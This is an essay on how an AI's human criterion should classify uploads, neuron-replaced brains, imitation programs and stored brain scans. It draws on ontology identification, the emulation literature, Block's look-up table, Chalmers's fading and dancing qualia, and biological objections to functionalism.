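# Which Computational Properties Make Someone Human, Which Physical Details Can Be Ignored, and Whether Uploads Count

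## What it means to count as human for an AI's values

Many proposals for advanced artificial intelligence aim to build a system that serves human beings, for example by promoting what they value or by doing what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. An AI's *value target* is whatever its builders give it to pursue or serve. If that target mentions humans, it needs a *human criterion*, a test the AI would use to decide which systems in the physical world are humans.

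Almost any sensible test of who counts as human gives the same answers for people alive today. The tests disagree about beings that have only some of what an ordinary human has. The main example here is the *upload*, a running computer model of one particular human's brain that reproduces the brain's internal causal workings as well as the person's behaviour. Nobody can make one yet, and perhaps nobody ever will. But a criterion that programmers write into a system now could still be in use if someone does, and it would then classify the upload as human or not, even if the programmers had never considered the question. The right answer depends on the philosophy of mind, on neuroscience, and on what people meant by "human".

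### Ontology identification

An AI may not describe the world in terms of people. Its model may consist of particles, or of learned variables that no programmer has labelled. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, call the set of things in a model of the world its *ontology*. The *ontology identification problem* is how to keep a goal attached to the same things in the world when the AI's ontology differs from ours or changes. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online encyclopedia of alignment, uses diamonds as its example.

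Suppose programmers who know chemistry but not nuclear physics want an AI to make as much diamond as possible. They define diamond as carbon in which each atom bonds with four other carbon atoms. In the AI's model, every atom has a type number, 6 for carbon, and a list of its neighbours, so the goal becomes a count of type-6 objects with exactly four type-6 objects on their lists. Then the AI learns that atoms have nuclei. If it adopts a new model built on protons and neutrons, that model contains no type-6 objects to count. If its design allows only models made of basic atoms, the simplest one that fits the experiments is a universe in which a giant computer, made of basic atoms, simulates nuclear physics. The AI then tries to make diamonds in the universe that contains the computer. The programmers wanted it to conclude that carbon had been nuclei with six protons all along, but Arbital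 offers no formula that would lead it to that conclusion.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, tried a partial fix by searching for the mapping between the old model and the new one under which each best predicts the other. It worked for an agent whose goal was to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believed had four squares but that turned out to have five. De Blanc called the method ad hoc, and it is not tractable for large models.

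Even successfully translating a definition into new terms settles questions that nobody meant to settle. Carbon-14 has six protons, like ordinary carbon, but two more neutrons. The old definition of diamond didn't address whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts, but the new one has to include or exclude it. Arbital says that a definition of "person" based on brain regions and cognitive abilities will similarly determine whether chimpanzees count, as a side effect of where its thresholds are set. A definition based on living neurons would determine whether uploads do in the same way.

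A critic in the comments under Arbital's article thought the diamond story misleading, because nobody serious would define humans by hand inside a fixed model. The critic argued that an AI would learn from evidence what "programmer" or "human" refers to, and that the same learning would let it keep applying the word under a new theory of physics. That seems right for ordinary humans. It helps much less with uploads, because every example the AI could learn from is a living organism with a human brain, body and parents, and the examples don't show which of these properties matter.

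*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when one agent's concept is guaranteed to determine another's. The theorem applies to two agents who predict the same observations using different hidden concepts, where each concept accounts for everything that two parts of the observations have in common. One agent can be certain that the other's concept determines her own if and only if she could also work hers out from either part alone. The paper's example is temperature, which can be worked out from any sizeable chunk of a gas in equilibrium. "Human" seems to meet this standard for ordinary people, since either a blood sample or a recording of brain activity would show that someone is human. An upload might match the recording, but it has no blood. The theorem allows for small errors, but these are averaged across cases, so two agents could satisfy its conditions and still disagree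 about every upload if uploads were rare.

### Three questions inside one word

"Is it human?" can stand for any of three questions, and much confusion comes from answering one and taking the others as settled.

*Is this being a person?* Here, a *person* is a being with the moral standing that people usually give adult humans, whatever its species or material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes that standing as, above all, a very strong presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or making it suffer. Most people also grant it to infants, but they disagree about fetuses, great apes and humans incapable of consciousness. John Locke defined a person as "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection", which, given how this report uses the word, is one of several competing theories of who has that standing.

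*Do its wishes count as a human's for the value target?* This depends on what the target is for. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, would have an AI do what existing humans would want if they knew and understood more. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* defends excluding other mammals, alien minds and the dead from the beings whose wishes the AI consults. It includes very young children, and cryonics patients (people frozen after death) if anyone could still revive them. Much of the reasoning concerns fairness among the living and avoiding a fight over who gets a say. An excluded being may still matter a great deal, and the people included may want the AI to protect it.

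*Is it the same individual as someone earlier?* According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, most philosophers who have written on this since the early twentieth century favour some kind of psychological continuity. On such views, a future being is you if it inherits your memories, beliefs and preferences in the right way. Others hold that you are an animal and last as long as the animal does. The entry also distinguishes what makes someone the same individual from how we find out. A court may rightly identify a criminal by fingerprints, yet a person could survive the loss of every finger. Similarly, a DNA test would identify today's humans very reliably, but that would not show that DNA is what makes them human.

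Take Ada, an ordinary living adult who will serve as the example from here on. Any of the three questions can get a yes where another gets a no:

| Yes | No | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Wishes count | An alien with the moral standing of an adult human, under a target limited to existing humans |
| Wishes count | Person | A revivable cryonics patient, for someone who thinks that only a working mind has full moral standing |
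| Person, and wishes count | Same individual as Ada | Ada's sister |
| Same individual as Ada | Person | The embryo that Ada once was, for someone who identifies her with an organism and denies embryos full standing |
| Same individual as Ada | Wishes count | An upload of Ada, if she survives through her memories and character but the target covers only living organisms |

Several of these examples rest on disputed positions, but they still serve the purpose here because the positions are consistent and people hold them. An AI with a perfect theory of personhood would still not know whose wishes to consult, and proof that an upload is Ada would not by itself put the upload on the list.

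### Emulation, simulation and imitation

Uploads differ internally from other programs that resemble people. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an *emulation*, which reproduces its internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description. Software that runs games for an obsolete console is an emulation in this sense because it reproduces the bits in the console's memory and what the processor did to them, but not the voltages.

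They also give a strict version. A system has a state *x*. At each step, a rule *f* determines the next state from the current state and the input *I*, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule *g* determines the output from the state, O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state *X* and rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if it starts from a matching state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, *F* is the same rule as *f* under a one-to-one pairing of the two systems' states. A simulation that isn't an emulation can produce the right outputs through a different internal process.

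This standard is too strict for brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny difference at the start grows until the copy and the original do different things. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors stay below the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might well have done.

*Imitation* here means a simulation made by training a program on a record of someone's behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may reproduce the person's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of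 the writer's brain.

An emulation matches its original at some *level of detail*, the scale at which one describes the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels. Near the coarse end, the parts are whole brain regions and their connections. At the fourth level, they are individual neurons that fire, and synapses (the junctions between neurons) whose states change over time. Finer levels add electrical currents and ion channels across the cell membrane, then the concentrations of small molecules, then proteins and gene activity, and eventually single molecules and quantum interactions. "It works the same way inside" therefore means little until someone names the level. A program could match Ada's brain region by region without containing anything that corresponds to her individual neurons. How detailed an emulation must be depends on whether the brain has scale separation, meaning a level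 whose behaviour one can predict without tracking the finer levels.

Successful emulation would also leave the three questions unanswered. Sandberg and Bostrom rank possible achievements from a parts list up to an emulation that is recognisably of one particular brain. Above these they place three more: filling a human social role, having the kind of conscious experience the original had, and being a continuation of the original person. They do not say how these relate to one another, and their roadmap sets all three aside as poorly understood. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise set aside consciousness and the preservation of personality.

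### Five cases

Case A is Ada herself. She is a person under moral theories that differ on much else, and any value target that mentions existing humans covers her. The remaining problem is the technical one of finding her in the AI's model. Case A is less useful for choosing between criteria, because Ada meets all of them.

In case B, surgeons have replaced every neuron in Ada's brain with a device that responds as the neuron did. Holden Karnofsky describes such a procedure, one neuron at a time, in Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, and points out that it would not change the patient's behaviour, including anything she said about her own experience. Ada keeps her body, her home and an unbroken history. The case is hard because it separates pattern from material, which always go together in nature. The replacement is also gradual, so anyone who requires living neurons must specify how many.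 Neurons also release chemicals and grow new connections as well as firing, and how much of this the devices take over is unspecified in the description of B.

Case C is a full upload, an emulation of Ada's neurons and synapses running on a computer. It also removes her body and her unbroken physical history, and whoever owns the hardware could run ten copies at once, or run one at many times normal speed. A criterion that counts C as human must therefore also determine how many humans there are. C also carries a scientific risk that B's stipulation sets aside. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and mention glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and the chemicals that modulate neural signalling among the candidates. If something below the level of synapses affects what Ada does next, a model at that level is a simulation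 of her, not an emulation.

Case D is a program that engineers have trained to imitate Ada's speech and choices. Rough versions exist. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked both the person and this "twin" new questions, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, the twins scored 0.748. But random answers scored 0.629, and the same model scored 0.746 when given only 14 demographic facts about the person. Across participants, the twins' answers correlated with the humans' at about 0.20 on average.

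*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) cites a better result, in which agents built from interviews and surveys matched people's answers to a social survey 86% as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again. But Peng and colleagues note that outsiders can't check how far the interviews had already covered the test questions. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) adds, from personality questionnaires, that a low average error can come from guessing close to the typical person. So the imitations in these studies reproduce people like Ada better than they reproduce Ada herself. Future methods may improve on this, and a program might then fool her family. The hard part of case D is deciding what that would be evidence of, because outward resemblance, however close, doesn't settle what is happening inside the program.

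Case E is a complete scan of Ada's brain, stored but not running. Sandberg and Bostrom do not count a scan as an emulation, and a scan that isn't running doesn't think or want anything. But it may contain everything needed to produce case C. Arbital includes revivable cryonics patients partly because they will actually be present in the future. That reason seems to apply to a scan that somebody firmly plans to run, but not to an identical scan that everyone has forgotten. If so, whether E counts could depend on facts outside the scan.

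There are three competing views of what the criterion for being human should be in these cases. Computational functionalists hold that having a mind depends on running the right computation, whatever material runs it, so the criterion should be based on Ada's organisation. Their opponents in the philosophy of mind hold that a mind like hers needs living tissue, or some particular physical structure, which a computer lacks however faithfully it copies the pattern. The third view is that a human body, human descent or a place in the human community makes someone human. Similarly, some philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* base the full moral status of all human beings on species membership or humanity rather than on individual attributes.

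## The view that computational organisation is enough

If computational functionalists are right, replacing Ada's neurons with equivalent devices (case B) or running an accurate model of them on a computer (case C) leaves her mental life intact. That would remove one obvious reason for not counting B and C as human.

But a criterion based on Ada's organisation is unclear unless we define "organisation". The word could mean a system's outward behaviour, the procedure it follows, or how its parts affect one another.

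### What has to be the same

Two calculators give 56 for 7 × 8. One adds up eight sevens and the other looks up the answer in a stored table. They have the same *input-output behaviour* but run different *algorithms*, or step-by-step procedures. A third calculator also adds up eight sevens, but it has a separate circuit for each digit, while the first has one circuit that handles the digits in turn. Described as adding sevens, the first and third run the same algorithm, but they differ in *causal organisation*, the pattern in which their parts affect one another.

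In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), David Chalmers makes this last idea precise. He specifies an organisation by the number of components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the current states of all the components and on the input. Component *i* follows a rule s_i(t+1) = f_i(s_1(t), …, s_n(t), I(t)), and similar rules give the outputs. A physical system has that organisation if it can be divided into *n* parts that obey the rules, whether those parts are neurons or silicon chips. This definition is more demanding than Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition of emulation, which pairs the states of two whole systems but doesn't require their parts to correspond.

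Philosophers disagree about how much of this a mind needs. Michael Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, arranges their views on a spectrum. At the liberal end, behaviourists require only the right behaviour, actual and potential. Next to them, input-output functionalists require a brain, natural or artificial, whose outputs depend on its inputs as a human brain's do, whatever happens in between. Mainstream functionalists, whose view Pelczar describes as dominant, also require the detailed processing at the level of neurons to match. At the other end, those he calls organicists think that only a biological organism can have a mind like ours, even if a machine runs the same algorithms.

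| View | Does B have a mind like Ada's? | Does C? | Does a perfect version of D? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism | Yes | Yes, if it controls a body | Yes, if it controls a body |
| Input-output functionalism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mainstream functionalism | Yes | Yes | No, or doubtful |
| Organicism | No | No | No |

The answers for B and C assume that the replacement and the upload are accurate. A perfect version of D, the program engineers trained to imitate Ada, would send her body the same signals her brain would have sent in any situation. Existing imitations fall far short of this, but the ideal case shows where the views disagree.

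### Block's look-up table

The best-known argument against relying on input-output behaviour uses a machine that Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* in 1981. Block starts from the Turing test, in which a judge types remarks for, say, an hour and tries to tell a machine's replies from a person's. English has a finite number of words, so only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour. Block imagines an enormous team of programmers listing every one in which the second speaker's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say at each point. The machine stores the list, and when the judge types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge answers, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

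Block describes a machine that can reply sensibly to anything but, he says, "has the intelligence of a toaster". Its programmers thought of every joke it makes. Block compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other.

A lookup table could produce both typed replies and bodily movements. If a body's senses can send only finitely many distinguishable signals, a lifetime contains only finitely many possible sequences of them, and programmers could list a response to each. Pelczar describes such a case, which philosophers call Blockhead. In this thought experiment, surgeons remove a person's brain and connect the body by radio to a computer full of spreadsheets. At each moment, the computer finds the incoming sensory pattern on the open sheet, sends the muscles the signal listed in that row, and opens the sheet that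 the row specifies. If this were done to Ada, her family would notice no change in her behaviour.

Nobody could build Blockhead's complete table. Block mentions a rough count of 10^1500 strings for an hour's conversation, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he needs only a logical possibility, because behaviourists were making a claim about what intelligence is. That is a fair answer to behaviourists, but an AI that has to classify real systems will never meet a complete table. Any program small enough to exist that behaved like Ada in every situation would have to compute most of its responses, so perfect behaviour would be better evidence about its inner processing than Blockhead suggests. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought that the task of intelligence was to avoid this kind of explosion in the number of possibilities. Block points out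 that anyone who adds their condition to the definition of intelligence has conceded that inner processing matters.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to the argument, argues that the evidence that the machine lacks intelligence is in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process. Pelczar goes further and accepts that Blockhead has a mind. He argues that natural selection shaped brains both for thinking and for the way their outputs depend on their inputs, so thinking is a matter of that dependence. He admits that a mainstream functionalist can reply that thinking is also partly a matter of how brains achieve this dependence. He also considers Blockhead's inefficiency irrelevant, since human brains are less efficient than some brains we can imagine. If he is right, a perfect imitation of Ada would want what Ada wants, which is a problem for anyone trying to consult her wishes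 and not her imitator's.

Most functionalists draw the opposite lesson, but case D isn't a look-up table either. A trained program computes replies to questions nobody wrote answers for. When it repeats what Ada said in its training data, it echoes her as the chess player echoes the grandmasters, but when it goes beyond the data, any intelligence it shows may be its own. Block wouldn't deny that D is intelligent just because its inner process is unfamiliar. He thinks that Martians with a very different psychology could be intelligent, and that denying this would be chauvinism. So a mainstream functionalist can accept that D might have some sort of mind and still see no reason to think it has Ada's. D would fail a criterion that required Ada's organisation, even if her family couldn't tell the two apart.

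Block also has doubts about machines that functionalists want to accept. He imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and moves a robot accordingly. He thinks this computer isn't intelligent and merely mimics you when you do philosophy. He then suggests a variant, close to case C, that calculates the states of your neurons. Unlike Blockhead, this variant contains something that changes whenever one of your neurons does. Functionalists need a reason to think this difference matters, and Chalmers offers one.

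### Replacing Ada's neurons one at a time

Chalmers defends a *principle of organisational invariance*, under which any system with the same organisation as a conscious system, at a fine enough level and in the matching state, has exactly the same kind of experience. He intends this as a law of nature and accepts that exceptions are logically possible. A law of nature would be enough for a criterion that only has to classify real systems.

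He argues by assuming the opposite. Suppose that the surgery in case B ends with a duplicate of Ada that has her brain's organisation but no experience. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks, *qualia*, so the duplicate has absent qualia. Chalmers sets his example at a basketball game, and with Ada as the spectator it goes like this:

1. Surgeons replace one of Ada's neurons with a chip that does the same job. Tiny converters turn the electrical and chemical signals that arrive into digital ones, and turn the chip's results back into the kind of signal its neighbours expect. The surgeons then replace the neuron next to it and connect the two chips directly. They continue until no neurons remain.
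2. Each chip affects the rest of the brain as the neuron did. The organisation therefore stays the same at every stage, and so does everything Ada says and does.
3. Ada has vivid experience at the start and, by assumption, none at the end. Either it vanishes at a single step or it fades.
4. If it vanishes at a single step, one neuron decides whether she has any experience at all, and the surgeons could turn her experience on and off by swapping that neuron for its chip and back. Chalmers finds no jumps of this kind in any known fundamental law.
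5. If it fades, then somewhere in the middle Ada sees a tepid pink where she used to see bright red, and hears a distant rumble where the crowd is shouting. Yet she goes on saying that the red is bright and the noise is giving her a headache. On any view that ties judgement to how the brain functions, she believes it too. She is rational, attentive and wrong about almost everything she is experiencing.
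6. Both outcomes are very implausible, so the assumption is probably false and the duplicate has experience after all.

Much depends on step 5. John Searle, a long-standing critic of functionalism, imagined a patient who notices that she is going blind. She wants to cry out, but hears her own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers answers that no part of her brain could produce this horror. The remaining neurons do what they always did, and the chips do what the missing neurons would have done. A patient whose brain works exactly as before can't come to believe that she is going blind, unless beliefs can change without any change in how the brain works.

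Some real patients make mistakes as large as Ada's, such as people who have lost their sight but insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients' capacity to form beliefs is damaged, whereas Ada's works perfectly. Block has objected that this begs the question. If Ada believes on introspection that she sees bright red when she sees pink, one could well say that her introspection is malfunctioning, whatever its organisation. Andreas Mogensen (2025) discusses the exchange in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* and thinks that Chalmers's assumptions about introspection need a firmer basis. He also finds Ada's situation bizarre, though, and wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

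The fading qualia argument doesn't cover a duplicate whose experience is as rich as Ada's but different, say with blue in place of red. Halfway through the replacement she might see purple, and she needn't be badly wrong about anything. Chalmers addresses this possibility with a further argument, which he calls *dancing qualia*. Suppose the surgeons replace Ada's brain a tenth at a time. Red can't turn into blue in ten steps that are each too small to notice, so two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably in experience even though they differ in only a tenth of the brain. At the earlier of these stages, the surgeons could install the extra chips as a backup circuit beside the neurons they would replace, and add a switch between the two.

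When someone flips the switch while Ada is looking at an apple, the apple's colour changes before her eyes. Flipping it again changes the colour back. But her organisation is the same whichever circuit is in use, so she doesn't startle, mention the change or lose her train of thought. Chalmers finds it extremely hard to believe that anyone could miss such a change while paying attention. He adds that the molecules in our own brains change all the time while their functions stay the same. If material mattered in its own right, the colours we see might be changing now. We dismiss that idea because we think we would notice, but someone who accepts dancing qualia in Ada's case can't give that reason.

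Eric Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, is unconvinced because he sees nothing absurd in introspection missing a real difference if the front of the brain receives exactly the same input before and after the switch. In 1995 Chalmers considered dancing qualia the more powerful argument, but Mogensen reports that Chalmers now prefers fading qualia.

Mogensen's own reply addresses the fading qualia argument. Suppose that Ada's experience of the game is identical to a pattern of activity across her whole brain, and that it has to be *brain* activity, much as water has to be H2O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is happening in a brain. Partway through, it is therefore indeterminate whether Ada has her original vivid experience, but determinate that she has no other. She never sees tepid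 pink, so she is never wrong about seeing it. Her experience also doesn't vanish when any particular neuron is replaced, because "brain" has no sharp boundary.

This shows that someone who thinks minds need living tissue can escape the dilemma, but only by accepting that consciousness belongs to brain-wide patterns, not local ones, and that there can be no fact about whether a woman chatting about a basketball game is conscious. Mogensen calls his two assumptions plausible but controversial. Chalmers says he has no proof and has shown only that denying the principle has worse consequences than people expected. That seems a fair description of the state of the argument.

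The principle also has counterintuitive consequences. Chalmers imagines replacing Ada's neurons with tiny people who pass signals to one another, then having each person take over the work of several others until one person does everything with written notes. If the notes preserve the causal organisation, he concludes, the system as a whole has Ada's experiences. Block had already asked whether the population of China would have a mind if its members played the parts of neurons, and thought it bizarre to say yes. Chalmers answers that it is just as odd that a hundred billion neurons have a mind. Intuition does seem a poor guide here, but that also gives us less reason to trust the intuitions against dancing qualia.

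### How fine the organisation must be

If the argument works, it shows that Ada's experience would survive if surgeons replaced her neurons with devices that do for one another everything that neurons do. It doesn't show that neurons are the right level of detail. Chalmers requires a level fine enough to determine how a system behaves and how it would behave in other circumstances. He says neurons are probably fine enough, but something coarser might do.

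Replacement arguments also give some support to the coarser answer. Suppose the surgeons replace whole regions of Ada's brain, each with a single device that produces the same outputs from the same inputs by a quite different method. Ada still wouldn't notice anything, and what Chalmers says about her judgements seems to apply again. Pelczar uses a version of dancing qualia to argue that experience depends only on a brain's inputs and outputs, which would mean that Blockhead has experiences too. A mainstream functionalist can answer that the argument gets weaker as the pieces get larger. Chalmers says that if a switch replaced half the brain, one might reasonably think it had created a new person, who would have no earlier colour experience to compare with the new one. But he gives only a rough figure, perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the brain, for how much a switch could replace before this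 problem arises. Replacement arguments therefore give much stronger support to the claim that matching neurons is enough than to the claim that it is necessary.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, extends the argument from B to C. A process on a distant computer could replace a neuron and communicate with the brain by radio, and replacing every neuron this way would produce an upload. He says a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer depends only on organisation. If consciousness also depends only on organisation, an accurate upload of Ada is conscious. He leaves open whether the upload *is* Ada, since an exact twin would share her organisation without being her. An upload may also run much faster than a brain, and it has a different history, so C differs from B in ways the switch can't test directly. Engineers could slow the upload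 down before connecting it but couldn't replace its past, though Chalmers thinks it implausible that the past could affect experience without leaving any trace in the present system.

The discussion so far concerns an upload accurate enough to match every relevant part. In *Two flavors of computational functionalism*, Euan McLean separates two claims that people tend to treat as one. *Theoretical functionalism* is the claim that a computer simulation of a human brain, perfect down to the atoms, would have that brain's experience. *Practical functionalism* is the same claim about a simulation that captures the brain's workings only at some coarser level, fits on the surface of the Earth and runs at least as fast as real time.

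McLean estimates that one step of an exact quantum simulation of a brain's atoms would take more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Less demanding approximations would still need about 10^75 operations per step. Quantum computers might do much better, but he defines practical functionalism in terms of ordinary computers. Anyone who hopes for case C is therefore relying on practical functionalism, since theoretical functionalism could be true even if no conscious upload ever runs. McLean leans against functionalism, which he thinks may be useful but wrong, as Newtonian mechanics is. In a follow-up, *Is the mind a program?*, he objects to the practical claim because he thinks brains lack a separate level of software.

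He also thinks that the fading-qualia argument works only for practical functionalism, because a chip that simulated every molecule in a neuron would never fit inside a skull, and signals from a larger computer far away would arrive too late. Chalmers had anticipated something like this and couldn't see why lack of room should affect a point of principle. Each is right about a different question. Chalmers's law, if it is one, doesn't depend on what engineers can build. But the argument applies to actual uploads only if chips can do a neuron's job without simulating its molecules, and no thought experiment can show that such chips are possible.

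Functionalists also disagree about which workings of the brain matter. *Coarse-grained functionalists* think that a mind depends on fairly abstract organisation, such as the pattern of firing among neurons, and that the underlying biology is only a means to it. *Fine-grained functionalists* agree that organisation is what matters but think it includes much more of the low-level biology. In *questioning computationalism*, Abram Demski gives his tentative impression that philosophers are moving towards the fine-grained view, perhaps partly because they want to say what language models lack.

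Someone who holds that molecular detail matters can accept theoretical functionalism but reject practical functionalism. The more detail the right organisation must include, the fewer things other than brains will have it, and the less functionalism will differ from the biological view. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a classification of objections to AI consciousness, finds that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's fine-grained functionalism has much in common with a form of enactivism, a family of views that ties minds closely to life. If only a living neuron could do what a neuron does, functionalists and organicists would attribute minds to the same beings and disagree only about why.

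### Whether a device could do a neuron's job

Case B stipulates that each device responds as the neuron did, but an opponent can reject that stipulation. Demski asks how the device would get its power, and whether it would match the neuron's metabolism and rewiring as well as its firing. He says that if the device has to fit into the surrounding tissue exactly as a living cell does, the story begins to strain credulity, or at least to require tremendous advances in technology. Pelczar attributes a more systematic version of this worry to the philosopher Rosa Cao. In her view, a mind needs biology because biology performs functions that nothing else can.

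Chalmers first answers that none of this counts against his principle. If silicon can't do what neurons do, perhaps because no computer could calculate their behaviour, then no silicon system shares Ada's organisation and the principle doesn't apply. He adds that there is little evidence that neurons' behaviour is uncomputable. Mogensen agrees that the principle is conditional in this way. But even if the principle is true, it doesn't by itself give a functionalist any reason to think that an upload of Ada has a mind.

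A better answer is that the device has less to match than "every respect" suggests. It needn't weigh the same as a neuron or burn sugar as one does, unless the difference affects the rest of the brain. If it does, functionalists can add the missing process to the organisation that the device must reproduce. Chalmers did this for glial cells in 1995, and in 2014 for any part smaller than a neuron that turns out to matter. The match needn't be perfect either. The molecules in Ada's own neurons change from day to day and she still has a mind, so it would be strange to require a replacement to match them exactly.

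This seems to me the right reply in principle, but every process functionalists add to the list makes the device harder to build. If the list includes only firing, changes in synapses and a few chemical signals, someone could conceivably build an upload of Ada. If it extends to individual molecules, functionalists may still be right about what minds are, but there will be no uploads for an AI to classify.

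## The view that biology or physical structure is needed

People who doubt that an upload could have a mind like Ada's often disagree about most other things. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* names John Searle, Ned Block and the neuroscientist Anil Seth among the prominent theorists who think conscious AI is a distant prospect, if it is possible at all. Their reasons differ, and it is easy to confuse two claims that have quite different consequences.

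One claim is that only living matter can perform the functions a mind needs. Rosa Cao defends a version of this, and a functionalist can accept it because it concerns what materials can do. A second claim is that living matter contributes something to the mind beyond the functions it performs. Searle asserted this, Block thinks other theorists have neglected it, and a functionalist has to reject it. If Cao is right, nobody will ever build an accurate version of case B or C. If Searle was right, somebody might build one, and a system with Ada's organisation but not her experience would count as human under a criterion based on her organisation.

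### Whether another material could do the job

Functionalists usually assume *multiple realisability*, the thesis that many different kinds of physical thing can realise a single kind of mental state, such as pain (*Multiple Realizability*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam called it "overwhelmingly probable" that some psychological states are multiply realisable. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) treats the thesis as an empirical claim and thinks that forty years of neuroscience have made it less plausible.

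She argues that what a part does limits what it can be made of. Almost anything heavy can serve as a paperweight, but the more jobs a part has to do at once, the fewer materials can do all of them. Philosophers tend to illustrate multiple realisability with things that have one purpose, but neurons have many, and there was no evolutionary pressure to keep them separate. The molecule ATP, for example, carries energy inside cells, but neurons and glial cells also release it as a signal, and its breakdown product adenosine affects neurons through its own receptors. An artificial neuron could use a battery instead of ATP for energy, but it would then lack some of the signals that neighbouring cells respond to. Its designers would have to add those signals back and tie them to how hard the device was working. A chemically similar molecule might not work as a substitute either. Guanosine also affects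 neurons, but its effects only partly overlap with those of adenosine.

Simulating the chemistry is possible in principle, but Cao points out that simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. If the total computation needed is large enough, the laws of nature rule out running the simulation in the time and space available.

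None of this makes living tissue special in itself. Cao gives the example of a green brain. The brain's greyish-pink colour isn't one of its functions, but there may be no green combination of materials that does exactly what a brain does. A green duplicate would then be impossible even though colour is irrelevant to the mind. Similarly, silicon might be unable to do a neuron's job even if being made of silicon doesn't in itself rule out having a mind. Cao says her argument is compatible with Chalmers's principle that the same organisation brings the same experience, but she doubts that B or C could have the same organisation.

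The best functionalist reply is that a mind may not need all of it. Cao herself cites the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta's point that living systems keep working in much the same way despite molecular changes and constant disturbances. The patterns that matter may therefore appear only in a coarser description, as the shape of a storm does. If so, a device could reproduce them without reproducing the chemistry. Cao doubts that such descriptions of the brain exist, though she is agnostic or even optimistic about them for narrow abilities under restricted conditions. Experiments could settle this disagreement about scale separation.

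*Energy requirements undermine substrate independence and mind-body functionalism* makes the related argument that unavoidable trade-offs between energy and information undermine the idea that the same mind could run on any material. These trade-offs are a good reason to expect uploads to need a lot of energy, but a weaker reason to deny that such an upload, if it ran, would have a mind.

Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, suggests another way a computer might fall short. Digital computers perform *Turing computation*, which means they apply a finite set of rules to a finite set of symbols, step by step. The computation depends on the order of the steps but not on the time between them. Brains may also do things this description leaves out. Seth's examples are continuous electromagnetic fields, the fine timing of signals, and chemical messengers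 that diffuse freely through the tissue. If experience depends on functions like these, someone could be a functionalist without being a computational functionalist. They could accept B, provided the devices had the right timing and chemistry, and still reject C.

Seth accepts that computers can approximate continuous and random processes, though usually not exactly. Sandberg and Bostrom consider an approximation good enough if its errors stay below the brain's own noise. But Seth also mentions functions that no approximation can perform, such as digestion. The disagreement about C is about whether experience is like digestion or, as Chalmers's comparison with a simulated computer suggests, like calculation.

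### What living tissue might add

Searle thought that understanding, like digestion, was a biological process. In his Chinese room argument of 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules, going only by the shapes of the characters, to produce answers that a native speaker could have written. He is running a program for answering questions in Chinese, but he doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, so a brain must do something more.

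A variant of the story comes close to case C. The man now works the valves of a system of water pipes, laid out like the neurons of a Chinese speaker, so that water flows wherever a signal would travel. Searle said there is still no understanding, because the pipes copy the pattern of firing but lack the brain's power to cause a mind.

Functionalists usually reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Chalmers said the same of the person who does the work of all Ada's neurons with written notes. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do everything in his head and still not understand Chinese. A functionalist can insist that his head would then contain a second mind that does understand it. This sounds absurd, but the man couldn't refute it by telling us in English that he doesn't understand Chinese, because he could answer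 only for himself.

Searle clearly rejected C. He was less definite about B than people often suppose, since he allowed that a material other than neurons might have the same causal powers. But sending the right signals wouldn't show that the devices have those powers, and he never identified what the powers were. An AI that adopted his view would therefore reject C but wouldn't know what to look for in B.

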